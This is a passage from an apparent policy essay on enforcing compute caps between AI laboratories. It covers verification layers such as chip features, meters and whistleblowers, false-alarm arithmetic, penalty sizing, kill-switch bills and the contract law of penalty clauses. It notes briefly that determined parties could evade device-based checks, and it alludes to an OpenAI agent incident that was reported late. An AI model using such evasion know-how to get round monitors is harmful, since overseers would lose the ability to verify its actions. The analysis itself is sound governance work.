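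An agreement could also restrict research that makes training more efficient. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how a verifier might check such limits and acknowledges that work of this kind could also guide evaders. Under such a restriction, an arbitrator would have to decide whether an experiment counted as prohibited research, which brings back the vagueness that a numerical cap was supposed to remove.

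### What current verification proposals can establish

Baker and colleagues start by asking whether a party's declared computing was what the party claimed, and whether it did any undeclared computing in known or hidden data centres. They propose six largely independent layers of evidence for computing that uses thousands of chips over several months.

| Layer | What the verifier obtains | Main weakness |
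|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Records of what each chip ran | Serious unsolved security problems; older chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors, such as power meters | An estimate of total computing | Unsolved technical problems; probably needs separate trusted computers for analysis |
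| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies with what the party declared | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Information gathered without the party's help | Third parties can't easily check it |

In principle, each layer could verify compliance by itself once fully built, but Baker and colleagues expect that, for now, a determined party could get around the layers that rely on chips and devices. The methods that rely on people need less preparation. A large AI project typically involves hundreds of employees, and the verifier could have many of them visit its office routinely, so that a visit wouldn't mark anyone out as an informant. Rewards might also help. Baker and colleagues cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which awarded whistleblowers about $600m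 in 2023 under a programme that pays 10% to 30% of the fines their tips help to produce. Because rewards also attract false accusations, they would be paid only for independently confirmed tips.

Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on computing in data centres today, but could after five years of serious effort. New security features on chips would take several years to reach enough of the world's hardware, whereas external devices might take as little as several months to build and install. Their scheme relies on cryptographic commitments, which are short strings calculated from a file. The developer hands over the string during training and keeps the file secret. If a dispute arises later, the developer can use the string to show that the file it produces is the original, and a neutral data centre that both sides have inspected can test the file without revealing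 it to either side.

This would be good evidence about a known cluster, because A could not rewrite its training records after an accusation. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses the same part of the problem by recording the data that enters and leaves a cluster. Neither method finds undeclared clusters.

Nuclear inspection is the closest model for detecting hidden sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency tracks declared material and uses on-site inspections, surveillance, environmental sampling and satellite images. The paper warns that the analogy has significant limitations. For example, nuclear work can leave particles that inspectors may find on a wall years later, but a finished training run leaves a file that its owner can move elsewhere.

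The most recent proposal, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), is by Chinese and Western researchers and examines how broad governance goals could be turned into specific, checkable claims. The researchers discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches. They add that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that practical, mutually acceptable arrangements still need research and testing. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong calls for tamper-evident records, not held solely by the developer, of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. If someone had read them, such records would have made it easier to establish what OpenAI's agent did in June.

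A clause signed today would therefore have to rely mostly on staff, intelligence and ordinary business records. These can be enough to start an investigation, but they often leave doubt about what happened.

### How much an alarm proves

Two numbers describe how good a verifier is. The proof rate, p, is the probability that the verifier detects and proves a real breach within the year. The false-alarm rate, q, is the probability that it wrongly finds a compliant party in breach within the year. Nobody has measured either for an AI agreement, so the following values are invented.

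Suppose that 5% of parties are in breach, and that the verifier catches a party in breach with probability p = 0.4 and wrongly accuses a compliant party with probability q = 0.02. Out of 1,000 parties, 50 are in breach and the verifier catches 20 of them. It also wrongly accuses 19 of the 950 that comply. Only 20 of its 39 accusations (51%) are therefore correct, even though it wrongly accuses just one compliant party in 50, because compliant parties far outnumber those in breach.

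If a second, independent check on the 39 accused parties catches 80% of the real breaches and wrongly confirms 5% of the false alarms, it confirms 16 of the 20 violators and, on average, about one of the 19 innocent parties. A confirmed alarm then has a 94% probability of being a real breach. Four violators whom the first check caught now escape, so p falls from 0.4 to 0.32, but the false-alarm rate falls much further, from 0.02 to 0.001.

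The result depends heavily on how common breaches are.

| Share of parties in breach | Probability of breach after one alarm | After the second check confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 76% |
| 5% | 51% | 94% |
| 20% | 83% | 99% |

An agreement between two laboratories doesn't have 1,000 parties to count, so the starting figure is a judgment about how likely the accused was to cheat. B will put it higher than A, so the two can read the same meter and reach opposite conclusions in good faith. It helps to agree on the standard of proof before anyone is accused.

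The second check is much less useful if it shares the first one's mistakes. If both rely on the same faulty power meter, the second might wrongly confirm half of the false alarms instead of 5%, and the probability of a breach would reach only 63%. Harack and colleagues suggest running two verification systems in parallel that depend on different trusted components. A power estimate also pairs well with a whistleblower's report, because a faulty meter doesn't affect what an engineer reports.

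The parties could instead run both checks on everyone and treat an alarm from either one as a finding. If the checks err independently, p rises to 0.88, but q rises to about 0.07 and only 40% of alarms would indicate a real breach. That rule would be reasonable for opening an inquiry but poor for imposing a penalty.

The difference grows over several years. A laboratory that breaks the cap every year has a 31% chance of escaping three years in a row when p is 0.32, against 22% when p is 0.4. This is one reason a lower proof rate calls for a larger penalty. When q is 0.02, a laboratory that always complies has an 18% chance of at least one false finding in ten years, which few laboratories would accept. When q is 0.001, the chance is 1%.

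Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes and red teaming, in which experts try to defeat a system to find its faults. These trials could provide rough values for p and q before the parties sign. They would measure only the chance of catching tricks the testers thought of, so the real p may be lower.

### Drafting for uncertain evidence

A party that expects an inspection to expose a breach may prefer to refuse access. The penalty for refusing access or tampering with a meter should therefore be at least as large as the penalty for the breach the party might be hiding. Baker and colleagues observe that in nuclear non-proliferation, refusing to cooperate can lead to a presumption of a violation, and that an agreement could also define refusal itself as a violation. Either approach lets the accuser rely on proof of a refusal, which is much easier to obtain than proof of what a training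 run contained.

But innocent parties also refuse inspections. Harack and colleagues cite Saddam Hussein, who obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors because he feared they would expose how his regime protected itself. After the 2003 invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles of the weapons he was suspected of hiding. An AI laboratory has trade secrets to protect, and a rival could demand an inspection just to learn them. A fairer clause would penalise a party only for refusing a form of access it accepted in advance, such as a test in the neutral data centre. It should also excuse a party whose meter fails by accident, provided the party reports the failure promptly.

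The agreement can also shift the burden of proof. After a confirmed anomaly, A would have to account for its chips instead of B having to prove what they did. This makes sense for known data centres because A holds the logs, and the cryptographic commitments would show whether A had altered them. It works badly for an accusation about a hidden site because, as Harack and colleagues explain, it is often straightforward to show that something exists but hard to show that it doesn't. Even if A opens every building it owns, B can still say there is another. The shift should therefore apply only to hardware the verifier has already identified, and even there some parties whose only fault is bad record-keeping will be penalised. If a quarter of the 19 wrongly accused parties couldn't reconstruct their records, about five would pay the penalty, compared with one under the second check.

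Lower penalties for self-reporting encourage a party to come forward before the verifier finds anything. In the example, a violator that keeps quiet has a 32% chance of paying the full penalty. If it cares only about the expected cost, it will report itself only when the reduced penalty is less than 32% of the full one. But a laboratory planning a breach can do the same calculation, so it never expects to pay more than it would by staying silent. The discount therefore doesn't deter deliberate cheating any better, but it can bring a breach to light early enough that stopping the run is still worthwhile. For this reason the discount should apply only to the money. A would still have to repay the compute and stop using the model.

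The case for leniency is stronger when the overrun was an accident, since nobody plans an accident to get the discount. The Medicare incident raises the separate problem of when the reporting period should start. A deadline of 30 days from the event would have passed on 19 July, before OpenAI knew what had happened. A deadline of 30 days from discovery would have fallen on 11 September, if discovery means the internal record of 12 August, and OpenAI's email arrived one day before that. The Australian government considered this far too slow. A limit of three days from discovery would have required the report about four weeks earlier, but the start of the period would still depend on the company's own records and on how hard it had looked.

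The clause could also require a regular search for breaches, such as a monthly review of compute logs, with a penalty for skipping it. OpenAI might accept something similar. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company would support mandatory reporting of breaches and had learned to give notice even with partial information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The company is also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. But self-reporting does not replace external verification, as United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues, because a company can only report what it knows and is willing to admit.

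Graduated responses let the verifier act before it is certain of a breach. Baker and colleagues describe a sequence for ambiguous findings in which the verifier asks for clarification, then investigates the suspicious facility more closely, and if necessary uses more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows. In an extreme case, it could demand that a party switch off some or all of its clusters during the inquiry. The enforcing parties could also impose part of the penalty, or impose it with some probability, so that nobody can commit a serious violation through a series of ambiguous ones.

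The numbers from the example make the partial penalty look less attractive. Charging half the penalty after a single alarm costs a violator 20% of the full amount on average, and a compliant party 1%. Charging the full amount only if the second check confirms the alarm is better on both counts, costing a violator 32% and a compliant party 0.1%. The parties could combine the two by also charging half when the second check fails to confirm the alarm. A violator would then pay 36% on average, but a compliant party's expected cost would rise tenfold, to about 1%. Partial penalties seem worth having mainly where no second check exists or where the same party keeps producing unexplained anomalies.

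A precautionary pause works faster, but 19 of the 39 parties stopped after a first alarm would be innocent. In the invented figures, where a compliant laboratory gains $5bn a year from the agreement, a 30-day pause could cost it around $400m. The other parties might compensate it if the inquiry clears it, which would also discourage rivals from raising alarms for commercial reasons. Without a pause, every step gives a guilty party more time. Three months of clarification and closer investigation would use up much of a lead that may last only four to eight months, so each step needs a deadline.

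### When a finding has no consequence

Someone still has to decide whether the evidence is sufficient. The technical proposals leave much of this open. Koopmanschap and Barten say they do not address who would run the control regime, what would trigger a response or how the signatories would resolve disputes. Baker and colleagues suggest that enforcement built into verification technology should need the approval of several parties, as a guard against abuse, but this would give the accused a veto if it were one of them. The United States and China would find it especially hard to agree on a judge. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* predicts that the two countries' rivalry over hardware, markets and talent will make even a safety dialogue vulnerable to concerns about access and verification.

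An accepted judge and undisputed evidence may not be enough either, as the European Union found when it applied its budget rules to Spain and Portugal in 2016. The rules require euro-area governments to keep their deficits within 3% of GDP or follow an agreed path back to that limit. Portugal was due to get below 3% in 2015 but recorded 4.4%. Spain's target for that year was 4.2%, and it recorded 5.1%. Neither government had hidden anything. On 12 July 2016 the Council of the EU, in which national ministers vote, formally found that they had not taken effective action.

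The rules then provided for a fine of 0.2% of GDP, or about €2bn for Spain. But on 27 July the European Commission recommended fines of zero, citing the difficult economic environment, the two countries' reforms and their promises to comply. The Council adopted the zero fines in August and gave both governments more time.

The EU had tried to prevent this kind of leniency with rules from 2011. Under them, a fine that the Commission recommends takes effect unless a qualified majority of governments votes against it within ten days, which makes it hard for ministers to spare one another. But the rules also let the Commission recommend reducing or cancelling the fine, and it did so in 2016. The American strategist Fred Iklé had already asked in 1961 what would happen after an arms-control violation was detected.

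In the decision's defense, both countries later brought their deficits below 3%, and the EU closed its procedure against Portugal in 2017 and Spain in 2019. A fine might only have added to the deficits. But any government considering a breach had now seen the Council find a breach and impose no fine. Waiving penalties can weaken deterrence as much as a failure of monitoring does. If the deciding body in the compute example waived half of all penalties, a violator's chance of paying would fall from 32% to 16%.

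The parties can reduce that risk by letting the deciding body rule only on whether a breach occurred, with the penalty following automatically from the agreement. Only the injured party could then waive it. An automatic penalty would also fall on the roughly one in 18 parties confirmed in breach that had actually complied, so the accused would need a quick appeal on the facts, though not on the amount.

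## Setting the amount

If nobody can appeal against the amount, the parties have to get it roughly right when they sign. They can start from how much a breach harms the injured party or how much the violator gains from it.

### The victim's loss or the violator's gain

In the example, a payment equal to laboratory B's $2bn loss leaves laboratory A with $1bn of its $3bn gain, even if the verifier proves every breach.

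Many economists would accept that outcome in an ordinary contract. Suppose a workshop has promised a machine to one customer for $100,000, and a second customer who needs it more offers $150,000. The workshop sells to the second customer and pays the first customer $20,000, which covers the trouble of finding another machine. Nobody is worse off, and the machine goes to the customer who values it most. A penalty of $60,000 would have blocked the sale, unless the first customer agreed to release the workshop for a share of the extra $50,000. Critics of efficient breach think the workshop should have had to ask for that release anyway.

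The defence works only if the payment covers the victim's loss and nobody else gets hurt. A compute breach meets neither condition, because B can't buy back lost lead time and outsiders bear the added risk. If the parties added the $10bn expected cost to outsiders from the earlier example to B's $2bn, a loss-based sum would come to $12bn and A would comply. But the catastrophe behind the $10bn and its probability were both invented, and two laboratories negotiating a real clause would have little better evidence to use.

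The legal scholar Robert Cooter argued in *Prices and Sanctions* (1984) that a price suits an activity whose harm officials can measure, because they can charge for the harm and let people decide how much of the activity to carry on. A sanction is better when officials know what conduct they want but can't measure the harm well. Parties that have agreed on a limit of 1e27 FLOP have already decided what conduct they want, so they should base the penalty on the violator's gain. That gain is also hard to estimate, but at least it consists partly of sales and investment that leave records.

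### The deterrence condition

The standard way to turn a gain into a penalty goes back to the economist Gary Becker's 1968 essay *Crime and Punishment*, which treats an offender as someone who compares the gain from an offence with the punishment multiplied by the chance of receiving it. If the verifier proves 40% of breaches, a $3bn penalty costs a violator only $1.2bn on average, so A would still profit from a breach. The penalty would have to be at least $7.5bn, which is A's $3bn gain divided by 0.4.

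False alarms push the figure higher because a laboratory that complies may have to pay anyway. Let F be the penalty, p the proof rate and q the false-alarm rate. If B complies, A can expect $5bn − qF from complying and $8bn − pF from breaking the cap. Complying is at least as good when (p − q)F is $3bn or more. With G for the gain from breach, the general condition is:

**F ≥ G / (p − q)**

With the first check alone, p is 0.4 and q is 0.02, so F must be about $7.9bn. Requiring the second check to confirm the alarm lowers p to 0.32 and q to 0.001, which raises the required F to about $9.4bn.

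| How the verifier decides | p | q | Smallest penalty that deters | Compliant laboratory's expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect verification | 1 | 0 | $3bn | Nothing |
| First check alone | 0.4 | 0.02 | $7.9bn | $158m |
| Both checks must agree | 0.32 | 0.001 | $9.4bn | $9m |
| Either check is enough | 0.88 | 0.069 | $3.7bn | $255m |
| A weak first check | 0.1 | 0.02 | $37.5bn | $750m |

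The last column matters to a laboratory that intends to comply and is deciding whether to sign. The second check adds $1.5bn to the penalty but cuts that laboratory's expected cost by about 94%. Accepting an alarm from either check allows the smallest penalty of the imperfect systems but costs honest laboratories more than the first check alone. Expected costs also don't show how large a single wrongful penalty would be. A earns $3bn a year more under the agreement than it would in a race, so a wrongful penalty of $9.4bn would cancel just over three years of that gain.

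If the violator pays the other laboratory, these expected costs cancel out, because each laboratory expects to receive as much from false alarms as it pays. Deterrence doesn't change, since what A receives doesn't depend on whether A complies. But B would collect $9.4bn from a finding against A, true or false, which would give it a strong incentive to press a weak case. Paying most of the money to a third party removes much of that incentive, and B could still receive $2bn for its own loss.

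Becker also observed that a heavier fine can take the place of detection, and that raising a fine is cheaper than hiring inspectors. AI Futures Project reasons similarly when it suggests that, under a government willing to impose harsh penalties, staff interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough to verify how companies allocate their compute. It would still prefer auditors with extensive access. The bottom row of the table gives a reason for that preference. As p falls towards q, the required penalty climbs steeply, and when the two are equal no penalty deters cheating, because A is just as likely to pay whether it cheats or not.

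### What the formula assumes

The parties need to estimate G, A's gain from breaking the cap, and A knows more about it than anyone else. Suppose B thinks the gain is equally likely to be $2bn or $4bn. A penalty based on the $3bn average would be $9.4bn, which wouldn't deter A if the gain were $4bn, so the parties should base the penalty on the high end of the plausible range. In this example they can ignore the case where the rival has already broken the cap, because A wouldn't gain by breaking it too. In a strict prisoner's dilemma A would gain in both cases, and the parties would have to use the larger of the two gains.

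The formula also assumes that A cares only about money. If its leaders would pay another $10bn just to be first, G rises to $13bn and the penalty to about $41bn. Perhaps no amount would deter a government that fears permanent military inferiority. A must also be able to pay the penalty, because any amount beyond what it has adds no deterrence.

Delay also weakens a penalty. If A pays two years after the breach and discounts future money at 10% a year, F has to rise from $9.4bn to about $11.4bn. Delay can also separate the penalty from the executives who make the company's decisions. A chief executive whose bonus depends on the next model may have left by the time an arbitrator rules, in which case the shareholders pay for a breach from which the executive profited.

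Setting an enormous penalty to deal with all this would create other problems. A laboratory that could be ruined by the penalty for a metering error will stay well below the cap to be safe, or won't sign. Whoever decides the case may also hesitate to impose the penalty, as the European Commission did over fining Spain and Portugal. If the deciding body waived half of all penalties, F would have to double to about $18.8bn, and a body reluctant to impose the smaller sum would probably be at least as reluctant to impose the larger one.

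### Lump sums, rates and schedules

A lump sum is the simplest design. The parties agree on a penalty of $9.4bn for any breach of the cap, and the arbitrator only has to decide whether A exceeded it. But the penalty doesn't grow with the size of the breach, so it gives a laboratory that has already used 1.01e27 FLOP no reason to stop before 2e27.

The parties can charge by the size of the overrun instead. Spreading $9.4bn over an overrun of 2e26 FLOP gives $47m per 1e24 FLOP. If A's gain grows in proportion to the overrun, that rate deters both small and large breaches. If the gain grows faster than the overrun, the rate has to rise with the size of the overrun too.

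| A's overrun | Lump sum | Flat rate | Rate that doubles once the overrun passes 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the cap | $9.4bn | $0.47bn | $0.47bn |
| 20% | $9.4bn | $9.4bn | $9.4bn |
| 100% | $9.4bn | $47bn | $85bn |

These figures use the same p for every overrun, although small overruns are easier to hide. If the verifier proves only 10% of overruns of 1%, and q remains 0.001, the penalty for a 1% overrun should be about $1.5bn, three times what the flat rate gives. A minimum charge plus a rate per FLOP would handle this better than a rate alone.

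US environmental settlements use rising schedules of this kind. These settlements are usually consent decrees, which a court adopts as its own order, and they specify penalties in advance for breaking their terms. In 2007 American Electric Power, a utility with many coal-fired plants, settled a Clean Air Act case with the federal government, several states and environmental groups. The decree capped the yearly sulphur dioxide emissions of its eastern plants. If the company exceeded the cap, it owed $5,000 a ton for the first 1,000 tons and $10,000 for every ton after that. It also had to surrender emission allowances for twice the excess. For an overrun of 3,000 tons, it would have owed $25m and surrendered 6,000 allowances. For plants that exceeded a limit on their average emission rate, the company owed a daily penalty of $2,500 if they were less than 5% over, $5,000 if they were 5% to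 10% over, and $10,000 if they were more than 10% over.

The schedule suits a compute cap well because it combines a financial penalty that rises with the overrun and a requirement to repay the excess in kind. The government could rely on it because power plants measure their emissions continuously. A verifier looking for hidden chips would be in a much worse position.

This autumn, twelve states settled a lawsuit to stop Paramount Skydance from taking over Warner Bros. Discovery, which they had brought partly because they feared the merged studio would make fewer films. TheWrap's *Judge Approves Paramount-Warner Bros. Merger Settlement* reports that the court accepted the consent decree, and Skadden's *Quarterly Antitrust Agenda* (2026) reports that the takeover closed on 6 October. The settlement requires the company to release 30 films a year in cinemas in 2027 and 2028, and 32 a year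 from 2029 to 2031.

Paramount owes $30m for each promised film it doesn't deliver on time, even if it makes up the shortfall later (McGowan, 2026, *Paramount promised 30 movies a year to win Warner Bros*). If it doesn't make up the shortfall within six months of the year's end, it must also sell its stake in Miramax, an independent film company. If it delivered none of the 156 films promised over five years, it would owe $4.68bn, about 4% of the $111bn takeover price.

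McGowan calls the $30m a decent incentive but doubts that losing Miramax would frighten Paramount much. If Paramount missed the 2027 quota, it would have until mid-2029 to finish the sale. The decree's sale clause doesn't mention Paramount's separate right to distribute Miramax's library of more than 700 titles, which is probably worth more than the stake. Paramount would also keep the proceeds of a forced sale, so it would lose only the difference between what the stake is worth to it and what a buyer pays. A compute clause that makes a violator "divest" chips has the same weakness unless the violator has to give them up for nothing.

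Because the payment is a flat $30m, a studio can also weigh it against the loss it expects on a film. It will release a film expected to lose $20m, but might rather pay than release one expected to lose $50m, if it could do so without triggering the sale. It could also make a cheaper film. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Consent Decree* (2026) counts any feature of at least 75 minutes that the company produces or distributes for initial release in American cinemas. The states anticipated some of this by requiring at least 20 wide releases a year, on 2,000 screens or more, but up to ten films a year can still be small. Drafters of a compute cap also have to consider substitutes, because a laboratory will look for computing that the definition leaves out.

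Where the money goes is more promising as a model. According to TV Technology's *Paramount Settles Antitrust Lawsuit over WBD Merger*, it goes to health and retirement funds for film workers, a film industry charity and a fund that supports antitrust enforcement. Film workers would suffer from a shortfall, and no competing studio profits from alleging one. But the enforcers get a share, and the drafters of an AI agreement might not want its verifier to get one.

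Paramount also agreed to pay by the day, in this case to the shareholders of Warner Bros. Discovery, which it was buying. NewscastStudio's *Paramount-Warner Bros. Discovery merger delayed into 2027 amid antitrust lawsuits* (2026) gives the rate as about 0.28 cents a share for each day the deal remained unclosed after 30 September, capped at 25 cents in any 90 days. The payments came to around $7m a day and might have reached $1.7bn by the following June. They were a charge for delay more than a penalty for breach, but TV Technology expected them to make Paramount hurry once the states had settled.

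A daily penalty works when a breach is visible and the violator can end it. In the example, A's overrun amounts to 73 days of computing at its permitted pace, so $9.4bn works out at about $129m a day, and A would save money by stopping early. The parties have to specify when the penalty starts and stops accruing. If it starts when the verifier proves the breach, A pays nothing for a run it has already finished in secret. Because A keeps benefiting after training ends, the penalty should continue until A stops using the model.

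Penalties set as a share of revenue adjust to the size of the company, which helps in an industry where revenue can multiply within a year. A laboratory with $50bn in annual revenue would need a rate of nearly 19% to owe $9.4bn. But a start-up that has raised billions from investors and sells nothing would owe nothing, and it might have the most to gain from a secret run. The clause therefore needs a fixed minimum, and it should count the revenue of the whole corporate group so that A can't avoid the penalty by putting its laboratory in a subsidiary without customers.

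### Statutory fines for scale

The fines in existing AI laws give some sense of what legislators consider a large sum. However, they are set by statute rather than agreed between the parties, and most are for different conduct, such as failing to publish a safety plan or report an incident.

| Law or bill | Maximum fine | What that means for a company with $50bn in annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, prohibited uses of AI | €35m or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $3.5bn |
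| EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models | €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1.5bn |
| California's SB 53 | $1m per violation | $1m |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1m for a first violation, $3m for later ones | $1m to $3m |
| AI Kill Switch Act, a US House bill | $2m a day, or $20m a day for defying an emergency order | $730m or $7.3bn over a full year |

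A's $3bn gain is 3,000 times the California maximum for a single violation. A state prosecutor could allege several violations, but deterring A would take an unusually large number of them. The European percentage for general-purpose models would produce a $9.4bn penalty only for a company with revenue above $310bn.

The House bill comes closest to the figures in the example. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) says the bill would require developers of powerful systems to keep the ability to restrict, suspend or shut them down, and would let the secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. At $20m a day, fines would reach $3bn after a company had defied an order for 150 days. A few months can be a long time in this industry,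 so even that rate might not deter a laboratory that believed it was about to win. A violation would be easy to prove, however, since everyone would know whether the system was still running.

A separate Senate shutdown bill, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States but leave its use to the companies. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) mentions no fine. It reports that Kennedy tried to fast-track the bill on 16 September by asking for unanimous consent, but Rand Paul objected. The bill can still go through the ordinary legislative process.

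### When a fine becomes a price

A well-known experiment suggests that a penalty too small to deter can be worse than useless, whereas Becker's reasoning implies only that it is useless. In 1998 the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind when parents collected their children late. For four weeks they only counted late arrivals. Six of the centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels, a little under $3, for each child whose parent came more than ten minutes late, while the other four changed nothing.

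Late arrivals at the six centres rose over the next few weeks and settled at roughly twice their earlier level, with no such rise at the other four. In the seventeenth week the six centres dropped the fine, and parents went on arriving late just as often. Gneezy and Rustichini published the results in 2000 as *A Fine Is a Price*. One reading is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, stopped feeling guilty once they were paying for it, and didn't feel guilty again after the fine ended.

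The two economists also proposed an explanation that doesn't involve guilt. The contract with parents had said nothing about lateness, so a parent who was often late might have worried about a serious consequence, perhaps losing the place. Parents learned from the fine that the centre would do nothing worse than charge them 10 shekels. This explanation applies more easily to a compute agreement. Before signing, A has to wonder whether B would respond to a breach by racing, complaining to the government or telling the press. If a clause presented a modest payment as the only remedy, A would no longer have to worry about those responses.

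The comparison has limits. The study covered ten centres in one city for 20 weeks, and its fine was less than the price of an hour's babysitting, so it doesn't show what a large fine would have done. In another experiment, reported in *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*, the same two economists gave 160 students a 50-question test. Students who were paid nothing for correct answers got about 28 right. A tiny payment per correct answer lowered the average to about 23, but payments ten and thirty times as large raised it to around 34 or 35. That experiment tested rewards rather than fines, but it suggests that the damage comes from small sums.

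Unlike a parent running late, a frontier laboratory also has finance staff who would work out the cost of a breach whatever the clause said, and it may feel no guilt towards a competitor. Its engineers might, though. Some would refuse to work on a run that broke a safety promise, and an executive could find it easier to persuade them by describing the penalty as a budgeted fee. To make that harder, the clause can state that payment doesn't buy permission and that A must still stop the run, repay the compute and give up the model. The Paramount decree partly follows this approach, since paying its $30m per film doesn't release the company from making up the missing films.

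### Game theory models of agreements with compensation

The people Gneezy and Rustichini studied had no choice about the fine. *Good Agreements Make Good Friends* (2013), by the computer scientist The Anh Han with Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts, models players who can choose whether to enter an agreement with compensation attached. It simulates a population whose members meet in pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma and gradually copy whoever does best. Some players propose an agreement before each game and give up some of their payoff to arrange it. If the partner accepts and then defects, the partner owes compensation. If the partner refuses, the proposer doesn't play.

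Fakers and free riders can exploit the proposers. Fakers accept the agreement and then break it. Free riders never propose one but cooperate when somebody else does, so they benefit from the agreement without paying to arrange it.

In a simple version of the game, cooperating costs a player c and gives the partner b. The proposer pays e to arrange the agreement (two proposers who meet split this cost), and a violator pays compensation d. In a population divided equally between proposers and fakers, the proposers do better when d is greater than c + ¾e. Against free riders, they do better when e is less than ⅔(b − c). For example, if c is 1 and b is 4, proposers do better than free riders when e is less than 2. If e is 0.4, they do better than fakers when d is greater than 1.3.

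Raising the compensation above its threshold does not deter free riders, because they never break an agreement. Sharing the cost of arranging the agreement does address them, and Han and co-authors found that cooperation was highest when proposers insisted on it. They also found that agreements with compensation produced more cooperation than punishing defectors without a prior agreement, provided the arranging cost stayed within limits. For a compute cap, that cost is mainly the verifier's budget, which suggests that the laboratories should split it from the start.

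These conditions assume that everyone can see who defected. If the verifier makes mistakes and the violator pays its partner, the expected transfer is d multiplied by (p − q), the same factor as in the deterrence condition. When both checks are required, the compensation rises from 1.3 to about 4.1.

Han and co-authors have also modelled an AI race in which each team chooses between developing safely and cutting corners. A team that cuts corners moves s times as fast but runs a risk r of a disaster that destroys everything it has gained. When the prize for finishing first is much larger than all other income, two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones if r is above 1 − 1/s. Safe behaviour spreads by itself only when r is above 1 − 1/(3s). If cutting corners makes a team 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. When r is between these thresholds, both teams would be better off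 developing safely, but competition leads them to cut corners.

The researchers' 2022 paper, *Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-Regulation in AI Development*, compares two ways of dealing with that middle range. Punishing every team that cuts corners can restore safety there, but it also slows development when the risk is low enough that speed benefits the teams. The other approach lets each team choose whether to make a binding promise and punishes only those that break one. In the model, this second approach produced good results at all levels of risk, which is encouraging for agreed penalties.

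The model's definition of a good result, however, counts only what the teams win and lose. With s at 1.5, it treats a 30% risk of disaster as acceptable because racing still benefits the teams on average. People outside the race might disagree, and counting their losses would lower the risk at which safe development is preferable. The simulations also assume that many players copy successful strategies over many rounds, whereas a handful of laboratories may get only one chance to make an agreement work.

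A laboratory that doesn't sign owes no penalty, whatever the terms of the penalty clause. In the 2013 model, the proposers respond by refusing to play. B can't refuse to share a market with A, so its closest option is to refuse to cap its own compute unless A signs. If A stays out, it earns $8bn if B keeps to the cap anyway, but only $2bn if B races. If A signs and complies, it earns $5bn, less about $9m in expected costs from false alarms. A's decision therefore depends on whether it believes B would race, which would cost B $1bn a year.

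## Making the clause enforceable between companies

A penalty of $7.9bn deters laboratory A only if A expects to have to pay it. A company that owes that much will ask its lawyers how to avoid paying, and they would have two promising arguments: that the sum is too high for a court to enforce, and that the two laboratories, as competitors, had no right to agree on a cap.

### The penalty rule in England

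Common-law courts usually hold businesses to what they sign, but the penalty rule is an exception. Its classic statement comes from Dunlop v New Garage, a 1914 House of Lords case. A dealer had bought tyres from Dunlop, promising not to resell them below list price and to pay £5 for each tyre that broke this promise. Dunlop could hardly have proved that one discounted tyre cost it £5, but widespread discounting would have damaged its network of dealers, and the Lords let it collect.

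Lord Dunedin, one of the judges, gave four guidelines that lawyers relied on for the next century. A sum is a penalty if it is extravagant compared with the greatest loss anyone could conceivably prove. It is also a penalty if the breach is only a failure to pay money and the agreed sum is more than the amount due. Courts presume that a single lump sum is a penalty if it covers both trivial and serious breaches. However, the parties may fix a sum even when the loss is almost impossible to estimate, since that is when an agreed figure is most useful.

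In 2015 the UK Supreme Court replaced this approach with a broader one in two cases decided together. In Cavendish v Makdessi, the founder of an advertising group had sold part of his stake for a price payable in instalments and promised not to compete with the group. If he broke that promise, he would lose the remaining instalments and have to sell the rest of his shares at a price that ignored goodwill. He accepted for the purposes of the case that he had broken it. The group had settled its own claim against him for $500,000, far less than he stood to lose under the clause.

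In the other case, ParkingEye v Beavis, a driver overstayed the free two-hour limit at a retail car park by 56 minutes. The company that ran the car park charged the driver £85, although it had lost almost nothing.

The court enforced both terms. It held that a clause is a penalty only if it imposes a burden "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" that the innocent party has in performance. That interest can go beyond compensation. The buyer of the advertising group wanted to protect the goodwill it had paid for, and the car park operator wanted drivers to leave so that others could park. Punishment for its own sake is not a legitimate interest. The judges added a strong initial presumption that well-advised parties of similar bargaining power are the best judges of what is legitimate in the contracts they negotiate. Lord Toulson dissented in the parking case, partly because £85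 is a lot of money to someone whose basic state pension is £115 a week. That reasoning would be unlikely to help a frontier laboratory in a dispute with another.

### The American test

American courts look more closely at the loss. Many follow section 356 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of the case law by the American Law Institute. It allows an agreed sum that is reasonable given the anticipated or actual loss and the difficulty of proving that loss. A term that fixes an unreasonably large sum is unenforceable. According to the official comment, the harder the loss is to prove, the easier it is to show that the sum is reasonable.

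In California, where several leading developers have their headquarters, a party that challenges the clause in a commercial contract has to show that the clause was unreasonable when the parties signed. But the state's Supreme Court requires a reasonable relationship between the sum and the range of harm that the parties could have anticipated, so a laboratory can't enforce the clause simply by showing that its rival agreed to it.

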